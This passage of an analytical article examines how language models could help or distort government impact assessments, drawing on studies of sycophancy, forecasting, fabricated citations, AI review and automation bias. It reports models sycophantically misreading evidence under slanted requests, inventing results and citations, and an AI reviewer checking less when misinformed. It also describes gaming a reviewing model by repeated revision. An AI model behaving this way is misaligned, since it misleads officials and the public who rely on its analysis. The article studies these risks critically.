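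When the model was given a real effect and asked for harsh criticism, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 answers. It never did so after a neutral request. This matters for deregulation because an official may ask a model only for reasons to repeal a rule. HUD's SweetREX process already made deletion the default for staff.

When asked for the strongest positive case about the study that was too small to show whether there was an effect, all 30 answers misread the results, mostly by saying too confidently that there was no effect. These errors did not give the user the positive finding requested, so it would be misleading to count every error under pressure as sycophancy. Answers about the misleading effect contained no factual errors under any request, perhaps because the summary included a failed check that made the problem obvious.

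The way a choice is presented can influence a model even when it isn't told what to conclude. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave models a decision task designed for people, with cues such as a default option, a suggestion or highlighted information. The models responded far more strongly than humans to weak cues, which sometimes improved their choices and sometimes made them worse. Newer reasoning models behaved more like humans only in some configurations. The task did not involve statistical analysis, but the results suggest that labelling an option "preferred" in a draft assessment could influence a model more than it would a person.

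Sycophancy can also make users more confident. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people discuss real personal conflicts with an AI system. Sycophantic answers left them more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the system. The experiment did not involve policymaking, but an official who discussed a favoured rule with a sycophantic model might become more certain of it too.

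### Disagreement without pressure

Agents can reach opposite conclusions even when nobody asks for a particular answer. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a large American investment fund and asked them to test six hypotheses about the market. City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, reports that agents who measured trading volume in dollars found the opposite trend from those who measured it in shares. The agents did not agree more after another AI reviewed their work, but they did after seeing leading papers on similar questions, because they copied the papers' methods.

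Human experts also disagree on such questions. Of 29 teams that analysed the referee data in an earlier study, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. But additional analyses are now cheaper: one by an agent in Miao and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. An official could therefore run dozens in a day, using neutral prompts that a model would have no reason to refuse, and keep the most convenient result.

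### From survey data to impact assessments

These effect sizes do not apply directly to impact assessments. Most of the experiments asked whether one thing affected another and counted how often agents said yes or found a significant result. A rule can be worthwhile without a statistically significant net benefit, so the rise from 10 to 90 percent is not an estimate of how many assessments a slanted request would reverse.

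An assessment usually involves many more choices than a survey question, including the baseline, the price of equipment, the number of firms that comply and the value of a life saved. Asher and colleagues' results suggest that these extra choices would leave more room for manipulation. But official guidance settles some of them. For example, US guidance says agencies should report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, which makes it harder to report only the convenient one.

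The experiments also supplied the data, which analysts working on a real rule often lack. The fabricated results in the reproduction experiment are worrying because a model pressed to finish an assessment might fill such a gap with an invented number.

Most of the agents worked alone, with no economist, lawyer or public comment to challenge them. In a real department, colleagues could catch some of the slant, as the auditor did in Bertran et al. But those colleagues may work for the minister who wants the rule, so the experiments could also understate the pressure there.

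The human comparison has a similar weakness. The researchers on the 71 teams had their own political views, but their superiors had not already chosen the answer, as happens to some economists at US agencies. A fair test would ask both the models and experienced government economists to assess the same rule after a minister had announced it.

### Eight analyses of the filter rule

The chimney filter example shows how a slanted request could work without any false numbers. Suppose the filters bring benefits of 12 million a year for 12 years, and there are good reasons to discount them at either 3 or 7 percent. Analysts might count the full benefits, or only 90 percent if some factories will probably run their filters badly. The cost might be the supplier's estimate of 100 million, or 115 million if older chimneys need extra work.

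Two options for each of three choices give eight analyses. For example, at a discount rate of 3 percent, full benefits are worth 119.4 million today, so 90 percent of them are worth 107.5 million. Subtracting a cost of 115 million leaves a loss of 7.5 million.

| Discount rate | Benefits counted | Net present value if the cost is 100 million | Net present value if the cost is 115 million |
|---|---|---|---|
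| 3 percent | All | +19.4 million | +4.4 million |
| 3 percent | 90 percent | +7.5 million | −7.5 million |
| 7 percent | All | −4.7 million | −19.7 million |
| 7 percent | 90 percent | −14.2 million | −29.2 million |

Three of the eight analyses favour the rule. A model asked for the best case for the rule could report a gain of 19.4 million, and one asked for the case against it could report a loss of 29.2 million. Both could give a respectable reason for every assumption. A more careful advocate of the rule might choose the gain of 4.4 million, because using the higher cost makes the analysis look cautious.

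Repeated neutral requests could have the same result. If each request returned one of the eight analyses at random, the chance that five requests all produced analyses against the rule would be (5/8)⁵, or about 10 percent. An official who asked five times would therefore have about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one analysis in favour.

Publishing all eight results would show readers that the rule loses money at 7 percent whatever the cost and benefits, and that at 3 percent it loses money only if the cost is higher and the benefits are lower. Ministers would then have to defend the choice of 3 percent openly. Governments could require departments to report alternatives in this way.

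Miao and colleagues propose the m-value to show how unusual a reported result is among the reasonable analyses. It is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. Only one of the eight filter analyses gives a result as high as 19.4 million, so that result has an m-value of 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. The gain of 4.4 million has an m-value of 2 × 3/8, or 0.75, and would look ordinary even though most of the analyses go against the rule. The measure is better at finding extreme results than modest ones chosen because they fall just on the preferred side of zero. It also needs many more than eight analyses. Miao and colleagues used 4,392 for the immigration question, at a cost of about $100.

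Readers of a full table must still decide what it means. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, raises this difficulty about spreads of results in general. Nobody has shown that the eight analyses are equally likely to be right, so three favourable results out of eight do not mean there is a 37.5 percent chance that the filters are worthwhile. The count also depends on what the department includes. Adding the 2 percent discount rate from the 2023 US guidance would produce four more analyses, three of them favourable, bringing the total to six out of twelve. A department that could choose its list of alternatives after seeing the results could slant the table as easily as a single estimate.

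## Tests of models as forecasters and as reviewers

An official who wants an honest answer could use a language model to correct some of the old failures. The model might forecast costs and benefits more accurately, check the evidence, find weak analysis before ministers rely on it, or measure what earlier rules achieved. Forecasting results are the most encouraging: the best systems now predict public events about as well as expert human forecasters, and models predict the results of economic experiments better than simple statistical methods. The tests on regulation itself are less informative because they compare models with official forecasts or public comments, not with the rules' actual effects.

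### Compliance costs

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) tested whether language models could estimate the burden of three rules. One Californian rule requires firms to assess the risks of how they use personal data, and another requires them to tell customers about automated decisions and offer an opt-out. The third, a federal proposal, would require companies with the most powerful AI models or computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate how many hours of work each rule would require.

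| Hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did, and that officials were probably underestimating costs. This fairly describes the estimates for the later years but not those for the first year, when ChatGPT's were below the official figure for the federal rule and mostly below it for automated decisions. The estimates also differed between models, with Claude's for the federal rule four times ChatGPT's.

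The official figure for that rule is also uncertain. The department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies, and Rinehart divided that total by 15 to get the figure per company. If only five companies had to report, the official figure would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

None of this shows that the higher estimates are more accurate, because Rinehart had no record of the hours firms actually spent. Asking a model to play a compliance officer may itself have raised the numbers, since people who do such work have reason to ask for plenty of time. Industry groups had also complained that 5,000 hours was too low, but a model trained on years of similar complaints does not provide independent confirmation. Past forecasts don't show which estimates are more accurate either. US agencies have overestimated the total costs of rules more often than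 they have underestimated them, and a 2018 federal audit that Rinehart cites found errors in both directions in paperwork estimates, including one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart then converted the hours into ten-year costs, and these totals appear to be about ten times too high. California estimated that the risk assessment rule would cost about $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. Over ten years, that is at most 207 + 9 × 62, or $765 million, before discounting, but Rinehart gives $4.4 billion to $7 billion. The totals based on the models' hours contain the same error, so the ratio between the two sets of totals is still usable. However, Rinehart's claim that Claude and Grok projected costs ten times higher compares totals for different numbers of firms. When both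 totals cover all 52,326 firms, the ratio is about six. A model that can run code could check this sort of arithmetic in seconds, which is probably a better use for it than guessing the hours.

### Forecasts of public events

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which expert human forecasters and automated systems built on language models answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best systems trailed the human team by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap in summer 2026 was 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 systems trailed the human team by 12 points, so an official who combined the answers of many models could do much worse than one who chose good models.

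The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected their predictions in 2024, so it estimated statistically how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledged that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

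Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Models may also be copying market prices. On questions that came with a prediction market's price, one older model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August no forecaster on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market price. This finding does not show that superforecasters are better than models.

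Copying matters for regulation because no market quotes a price for the effect of a chimney filter rule, so a model would have to estimate the effect itself. It would also have to forecast much further ahead. The spring 2026 tournament, which had 297 scored questions according to Metaculus, covered events that would resolve by May that year, while the benefits of the filters arrive over 12 years.

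A more basic difference is that anyone can look up in 2031 how many people near the factories fell ill in 2030, but not how many illnesses the filters prevented. Good forecasts of events, such as fuel prices or factory closures, could still improve an assessment's baseline.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, suggests that officials might get better forecasts from models that calculate base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Among prize-winning systems in one tournament, 40 percent of the top 15 explicitly calculated base rates, against 7 percent of the bottom half. This is the idea behind reference-class forecasting, and it has the same limit in regulation, where there is little record of similar rules. The review also cites an experiment in which 991 people made forecasts that were 24 to 28 percent more accurate when a model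 helped them, so the best use of a model may be to assist an economist who knows the industry.

Tests on old rules may not show how well a current model forecasts, because its training data may include what happened. A model asked to forecast the cost of the US sulphur dioxide programme may repeat from that data that power stations complied more cheaply than expected. According to research cited in the same review, instructing a model to disregard the outcome does not solve the problem, because models cannot reliably produce forecasts as if that information were absent.

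### Forecasts of what a policy will do

Some researchers have avoided this problem by testing models on experiments whose results came out after the models' training ended. Predicting an experiment's result is closer to impact assessment than predicting an election is, because it involves estimating an intervention's effect.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. The later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Cost-benefit analysis depends on the size of effects, and a high correlation does not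 show that the predicted sizes are right. If a model predicted every effect at twice its true size, the correlation would be perfect and every estimated benefit would be double what it should be. Survey experiments also measure what people say after reading something, while the benefits of a filter rule depend on how factories respond to it.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested how accurately models predict the size of effects. Models received researchers' published plans for economic studies and forecast the numerical results without internet access. The newest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from 21 papers first released in or after May 2026. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies from person to person.

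| Method | Median error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Predicting the average effect found in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Predicting no effect | not reported | not reported | 0.040 |

The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models did so 75 to 83 percent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. An official could use such ranges to decide which assumptions in an assessment most need better evidence.

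This is the best evidence so far that models could improve forecasts of benefits, but it differs from a test on regulation in several ways. Vivalt compared the models with statistical methods, not with government economists. Of the 39 studies that first qualified, 37 used random assignment and usually described precisely who would receive what. The other two, on school phone bans and on limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, are much closer to ordinary rules. Studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast, and a minister's announcement is rarely as detailed as a research plan. A few papers with surprising results accounted for much of the error, and better forecasts would be most valuable for rules with surprising effects.

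An error that is small in standard deviations can also be large in money. Suppose sick days near the factories have a standard deviation of 5 a year, and the filters are meant to save each neighbour half a day a year. An error of 0.053 standard deviations is then about a quarter of a day, or half the expected benefit. At a 3 percent discount rate, halving the annual benefit from 12 million to 6 million would turn the filter rule's gain of 19 million into a loss of about 40 million. Some of the error in Vivalt's study comes from chance variation in the experiments, so the models are somewhat more accurate than these figures imply, but an assessment would still need to show the range.

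*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) had models predict whether 153 recent policies would help or harm groups such as workers and companies. One approach scored 0.77, against 0.39 for always guessing the most common answer. According to the paper, these scores measure agreement with reference labels, not with measured effects on anyone's welfare. A model could therefore score well by repeating a common belief about who benefits from a policy, even if the belief is wrong.

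### Fabricated evidence in official documents

A good forecast also needs real evidence, and language models sometimes make evidence up. The best-known American case is a 68-page report on children's health, meant to inform a government strategy on chronic disease, that US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented at the White House on 22 May 2025. The news organisation NOTUS found that it cited studies that did not exist, some of them attributed to real experts in the field. The report also summarised some real studies inaccurately. *MAHA Report's Fake Citations A Red Flag For Experts* (Lee, 2025) reports that some references contained the term "oaicite", a marker that points to OpenAI's software.

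The health department did not answer questions about AI. A spokesman said the substance of the report was unchanged. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn scientific papers, said nobody could know for certain that officials had used AI, though the errors resembled earlier cases. He was more concerned that the department had published the report with the errors. Later versions introduced new mistakes and carried no correction notes.

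Jolie Apicella, a litigation lawyer, thought the speed of the work and the errors in it suggested post-hoc justification, with officials starting from conclusions and then looking for support. That is an inference from the finished document, but a model does make this way of working easier. Officials who looked for a supporting study used to find nothing if none existed. A model can invent one, with a plausible title, a real researcher's name and a finding of the right size. In the filter assessment, one invented study could justify the whole 12 million a year.

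Requiring a model to quote its source, and checking the quotations with software, can prevent some of this. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used the small model GPT-5-nano to sort 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on consumer protection online. The model had to support each topic it identified with an exact quotation from the response. Software then searched the original text for all 20,951 quotations and found 99.1 percent of them, leaving about 190 unmatched. The software identified these, so staff could check them without reading everything.

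This rate applies to copying from a document supplied to the model. We can infer little from it about how often a model invents a reference when writing from memory, or when an official presses it for support that doesn't exist. A matching quotation also proves only that somebody wrote those words. The model may have put the quotation under the wrong topic, or missed the most important objection in the same response. The children's health report cited invented studies and summarized real ones inaccurately. A search of a library catalogue would have exposed the invented studies, but someone would have had to read the real ones to catch the inaccurate summaries.

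### Models as reviewers of draft assessments

In December 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), Britain's scrutiny body, described several months of trials using models in its own work. The models produced good meeting notes, found relevant passages in hundreds of the committee's past opinions and wrote acceptable first drafts of routine documents. They were much less useful for judging whether an assessment was good.

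The committee had written a "master prompt" that produced draft opinions in the committee's style. When staff made the prompt too critical, it generated unhelpful objections to everything, and when they made it too lenient, it missed real gaps in the analysis. The useful range was narrow and varied with the quality of the assessment, so no single setting could suit every department.

Suppose 30 of every 100 assessments are unfit, roughly the committee's figure for first submissions. A harsh prompt might flag 28 of the 30, along with 50 of the 70 sound ones. Almost two-thirds of its warnings would be false, and departments would soon learn to ignore them. A lenient prompt might flag only 2 of the sound assessments but miss 22 of the unfit ones. A reliable reviewer has to catch most unfit assessments while raising few false warnings, and changing the tone of the prompt mostly exchanges one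 kind of error for the other.

The committee also found that a model could check whether an assessment had followed the Treasury's methods but not whether its assumptions were defensible in the circumstances. For the filter rule, a model could confirm that the analyst had discounted the benefits correctly, but it could not tell whether 100 million was a believable cost for factories with old chimneys.

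The committee did not name the model, say how many assessments it had tried or give an error rate, so its conclusion is expert opinion, not a measurement. It may also have had a reason to emphasise the need for experts. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision*, reports that in March 2026 a finance ministry official told lawmakers the government was considering whether the committee's work had slowed reforms. Still, the committee qualified its conclusion with the words "at least for now!" and has read far more assessments than almost anyone else.

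Models have improved a great deal since then, but the Regulatory Policy Committee does not seem to have repeated the exercise. In June 2026 its *Artificial intelligence* page still listed only the December post. Vivalt's results suggest that a current model could question at least one kind of assumption, the expected size of an effect. A model could have more trouble with an assumption about old chimneys, because the facts needed to judge it may not be in the assessment or anywhere else the model can search.

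The closest recent test used proposed rules rather than impact assessments. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulation from 2016 to 2026. They asked models how a proposed rule should change and compared the answers with what people had written. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched a real comment. The models criticised proposals in general terms, with fewer specific details, citations or arguments from experience than people gave.

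A criticism that matches no comment may still be right, since a model might notice something that everyone else overlooked. The difference in detail matters more, because agencies use specific suggestions. Among comments that Spangher and colleagues linked to a newly added provision, 26 percent had some of their wording copied directly into the final rule.

Most of the models also agreed with some groups more than others, accepting up to 68 percent of the points made by government commenters but as little as 26 percent of those made by labour unions. Telling a model to adopt a particular group's perspective did not remove the skew. For the filter rule, a model might mention the cost to factories and the state's difficulty in enforcing it, but not the workers who would have to clean soot out of the filters. A department that tested its draft on a model and found few objections could wrongly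 conclude that few existed.

Spangher and colleagues looked at what rules require people to do and left the agency's reasons for later work. Their test therefore doesn't show how well models would find a bad baseline or an unsupported cost estimate.

The committee has considered two further uses. One is to train a model on the committee's past opinions, though members wondered whether this would improve the analysis or merely teach the model to imitate house style. The other is to let departments get AI feedback on a draft before they formally submit it. This could catch simple mistakes early, such as a missing option or a sum that does not add up, but the committee worried that it might also teach people to game the review. That risk grows if a department also uses a model to write the assessment, because software could revise the text repeatedly until the reviewing model no longer flagged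 problems, without anyone improving the evidence.

The committee could arrange a fair trial without much difficulty. It could run a current model on each new assessment before its own experts reported, then count how many of the experts' main criticisms the model had found and how many of the model's other objections the experts accepted. New assessments would make a fairer test than old ones because a model may have been trained on the committee's published opinions.

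### Measuring what existing rules did

Governments rarely evaluate rules once they are in force, and cheaper analysis could help. So far, though, agencies have mostly used AI systems to examine the text of existing rules rather than their effects. HUD's SweetREX and Virginia's tool both looked for provisions that a statute did not require, a task that needs no data on whether a provision has prevented accidents.

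Thevenard (2026), in *AI as a Research Assistant for Regulatory Studies*, used a model to study thousands of comments sent to Brazil's telecommunications regulator. The regulator's records often did not show whom a writer represented, so Thevenard had at first classed 4,795 comments as coming from individuals. The model looked for explicit evidence that the writer belonged to a company or other group and quoted the passage. Thevenard checked each proposed change and moved 1,741 comments out of the "individual" category. Separate statistical models, trained on the text of the comments, predicted with up to 83.4 percent accuracy whether the regulator would accept a suggestion.

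The outcome in that research was the regulator's reply, which already existed in writing. The effects of a rule are mostly not written down, so a model that reads every assessment a department has published can list what each one forecast but not what happened.

In Vivalt's study, models drew 14,103 forecasting questions from research plans, but only 5,307 could be matched to a result in the finished papers, even though the researchers had planned their measurements. Only 1,459, about a tenth of the original number, passed every check for the main analysis. Impact assessments would probably yield an even smaller share of usable questions, since they often don't say exactly who will benefit, by how much and by when. The written record also has gaps. About 29 percent of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected were unusable, partly because files were missing or software could not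 read them.

For the filter rule, an evaluation would need the date each factory fitted its filter and what it paid, smoke readings from before and after, and health records for the surrounding area. It would also need the same readings and records for similar factories that the rule did not cover. The usual calculation is then:

effect of the rule = change near covered factories − change near similar uncovered factories

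If illness fell from 50 to 38 cases per 1,000 residents near the covered factories, and from 48 to 43 near the others, the estimated effect of the filters is 12 − 5, or 7 fewer cases per 1,000. Without the second group, an evaluator would attribute the full drop of 12 to the filters.

A coding agent could do this calculation almost for free, and could test how much the answer depends on which factories count as similar. The analysis would be as easy to slant as any other, because it leaves such choices open. Models could also help collect data. Agencies have repeatedly relied on outdated information about the pollution controls that firms already have, and a model could update it by reading thousands of factory permits, provided staff checked a sample. A model cannot recover a smoke reading that nobody took before the filters were installed, so the department has to decide how it will evaluate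 the rule before the rule takes effect.

The same records would allow a proper test of how well models forecast the effects of regulation. A department could collect forecasts from several models on the day it published its own assessment, store them, and compare them with the results at the five-year review. The models would be out of date by then, but the department could use the measured outcomes to test newer ones.

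## How well people check what a model has written

The Transportation Department and HUD both planned to have people check what the models wrote. In recent trials, professionals usually did better work with a language model than without one, but when the model was wrong, many followed it, even after training. The trials covered doctors, judges, law students and central bank staff, but none asked officials to find the errors in a draft rule or impact assessment.

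### The trials closest to government work

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland, which also regulates financial firms. Some staff answered questions about an insurance company's published report. Those with a tool built on GPT-4o scored 17 percent higher than those without it and took 33 minutes instead of 50. They did less well on questions whose answers were scattered through the report.

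Other staff analysed a large insurance dataset. Those who used the tool averaged 32.3 points out of 40, against 36.5 for colleagues who had only a spreadsheet, and they saved no significant time. The questions had known answers, so the tool's users submitted more wrong figures. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but the result gives little reason to think that staff would catch the rest. An impact assessment needs both kinds of work, and its most important numbers come from data analysis.

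The largest trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first got an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and only general training, and the third got only the general training. Districts with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, which is reassuring, but they measure accuracy only indirectly because a losing party has to notice a mistake and be able to afford an appeal. Training in how to use the assistant also led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to check.

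### When the model is wrong

Medical trials measure more directly what reviewers do with a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

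The researchers did not plant the model's errors. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65 percent of the time. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These groups are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, the pattern is worrying for impact assessments, which are full of citations. Making a model quote its sources helps to expose invented studies, but it could also make its misreading of a real study more persuasive.

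*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The group given the errors had the right first-choice diagnosis 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 percent of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

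The most encouraging result comes from software that reads images of lung tissue rather than from a language model. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful error from the software in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. However, the software was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists adopted a harmful error in a tenth of the cases where there was one to catch. The low overall rate may partly reflect the software's accuracy, not just careful review.

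Lawyers have strong reasons to check what they file, since judges can fine them for false citations. Yet Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a database of more than 1,400 court cases involving AI errors, which by mid-2026 was growing by a steady 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Some of these filings came from people representing themselves. The counts don't give an error rate, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and nobody knows how many filings involved AI.

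Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of them. Its overall score, which also penalizes false alarms, was 55 percent, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A lawyer would still have had to look up most of the citations it flagged.

### Time pressure, warnings and required reasons

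Time pressure seems to make errors worse, though not always more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in about 7 percent of assessments, with or without a time limit, but their final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

In *Thinking fast slow and artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and an optional AI assistant, which they had secretly set to give that wrong answer on randomly chosen puzzles. In the first experiment, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 79.8 percent of the time. People with access to it were also more confident than those without, although about half its answers were wrong. Later experiments added time pressure, then cash rewards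 and feedback after each puzzle. With rewards and feedback, people followed wrong answers less often, but they still did so. The participants were not professionals checking work in their own field, so the 79.8 percent figure is probably a poor guide to how an experienced economist would behave.

Warning people about a model's weaknesses does not always make them check its work. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which students were warned that ChatGPT is weak at summarising academic sources and at complex mathematics. The warning made them more likely to verify summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the mathematics. Some students said they already trusted the model with numbers, and some said the time limit had stopped them from checking. An official who believes that software is good at arithmetic might likewise check an assessment's citations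 but not its net present value.

Many proposals would require reviewers to give reasons, but these trials provide only indirect evidence on whether this helps. Chanda and colleagues made physicians judge whether each source supported the model's answer, and the trial in Pakistan graded physicians on the evidence they gave for and against a diagnosis. Wrong advice still misled physicians in both trials. Neither trial had a comparison group without these demands, so the demands may have helped somewhat. It also matters who has to give reasons, because unequal demands, such as SweetREX's, encourage people to agree with the model.

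### How many errors survive

Suppose a proposed rule and its assessment contain 400 statements that somebody could check, such as cost figures, citations and cross-references. If 1 percent are wrong, the draft has four errors on average. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors leaves each statement with a 0.2 percent chance of being wrong in the published version. The chance that at least one error survives is then:

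1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55 percent

| Statements wrong in the draft | Errors the reviewer catches | Average errors left per rule | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.0 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.32 | 27% |

If 1 percent of statements are wrong, the reviewer would have to catch nearly 99 percent of the errors to reduce the chance of leaving one in a rule to 5 percent. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If they cluster, fewer rules will contain errors, but those that do will contain more. Many surviving errors will be harmless, such as a wrong page number, but one wrong definition could exclude a whole territory from a grant.

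Faster drafting increases the total number of errors if a department uses it to publish more rules. A department that publishes 20 such rules a year would leave about 16 errors in them. If a model let it publish 100, it would leave about 80 errors with equally careful review. With the same number of reviewers, each rule would get a fifth of the attention. If the catch rate then fell to 50 percent, 200 errors would remain.

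Better models reduce the number of errors in a draft, but they also give reviewers a reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked out what would happen if a reviewer weighed the minutes spent checking against the cost of a missed error. In this model, a draft contains at most one error that matters, and the chance of finding it in V minutes is:

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

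Here κ is the average time a reviewer takes to find an existing error. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, the time to repair an error at 10 minutes and the later loss from missing one at 600 minutes. If 10 percent of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each for about 12 minutes. If a better model cuts that to 2 percent, about 4 minutes is enough. In both cases about 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error, so the better model saves time but does not make the published work more accurate. Accuracy starts to improve only when the model is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

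This best case assumes the reviewer knows how often the model is wrong. A reviewer who thinks 1 percent of drafts contain an error when the true figure is 10 percent would stop after less than a minute and let through about 8.5 percent. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking figures in briefs about companies. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when told the truth, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. The experiment did not include human reviewers, who may not weigh time and cost as precisely.

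### The comparison with human drafts

People also make mistakes when they draft alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial got 29 percent of questions wrong before they saw any advice. If officials writing without a model also got 1 percent of statements wrong, each of their rules would have the same 55 percent chance of containing an error.

In the most relevant comparison, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with no AI, with a tool that searches legal sources, or with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Both AI tools improved the quality of the work. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with the search tool contained about as many fabrications as work done without AI, while o1-preview added new ones. A model that works from real sources may therefore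 fabricate no more than a person does. But a study cited by Lijo gave management consultants a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities. Those with the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

Even a model as accurate as people would leave more errors if output grew. To publish 100 rules a year and still leave only 16 errors, the department would need a model that got 0.2 percent of statements wrong, a fifth of the human rate in the example, and reviewers who stayed as careful as before.

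### Writing with an opinionated model

A model can also influence a reviewer while the draft is being written. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty, some with an assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the assisted writers' opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of its words shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

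Most people who wrote with biased AI auto-complete did not notice the bias, and about three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

The researchers measured only short-term effects, and a longer experiment found much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on a universal basic income. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The participants weren't writing the arguments themselves, which may partly explain the smaller influence. Nobody has tested how an official's views change after months of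 drafting with a slanted model.

Models also change how a text comes across, even if the writer's opinion stays the same. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people in the UK to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own view on a political question. They changed it only 23 percent of the time, and mostly in small ways. Readers who did not know who or what had written each paragraph rated the writers 7.8 points out of 100 more confident and 4.5 points more extreme when the paragraph was AI-assisted than when the same people had written alone.

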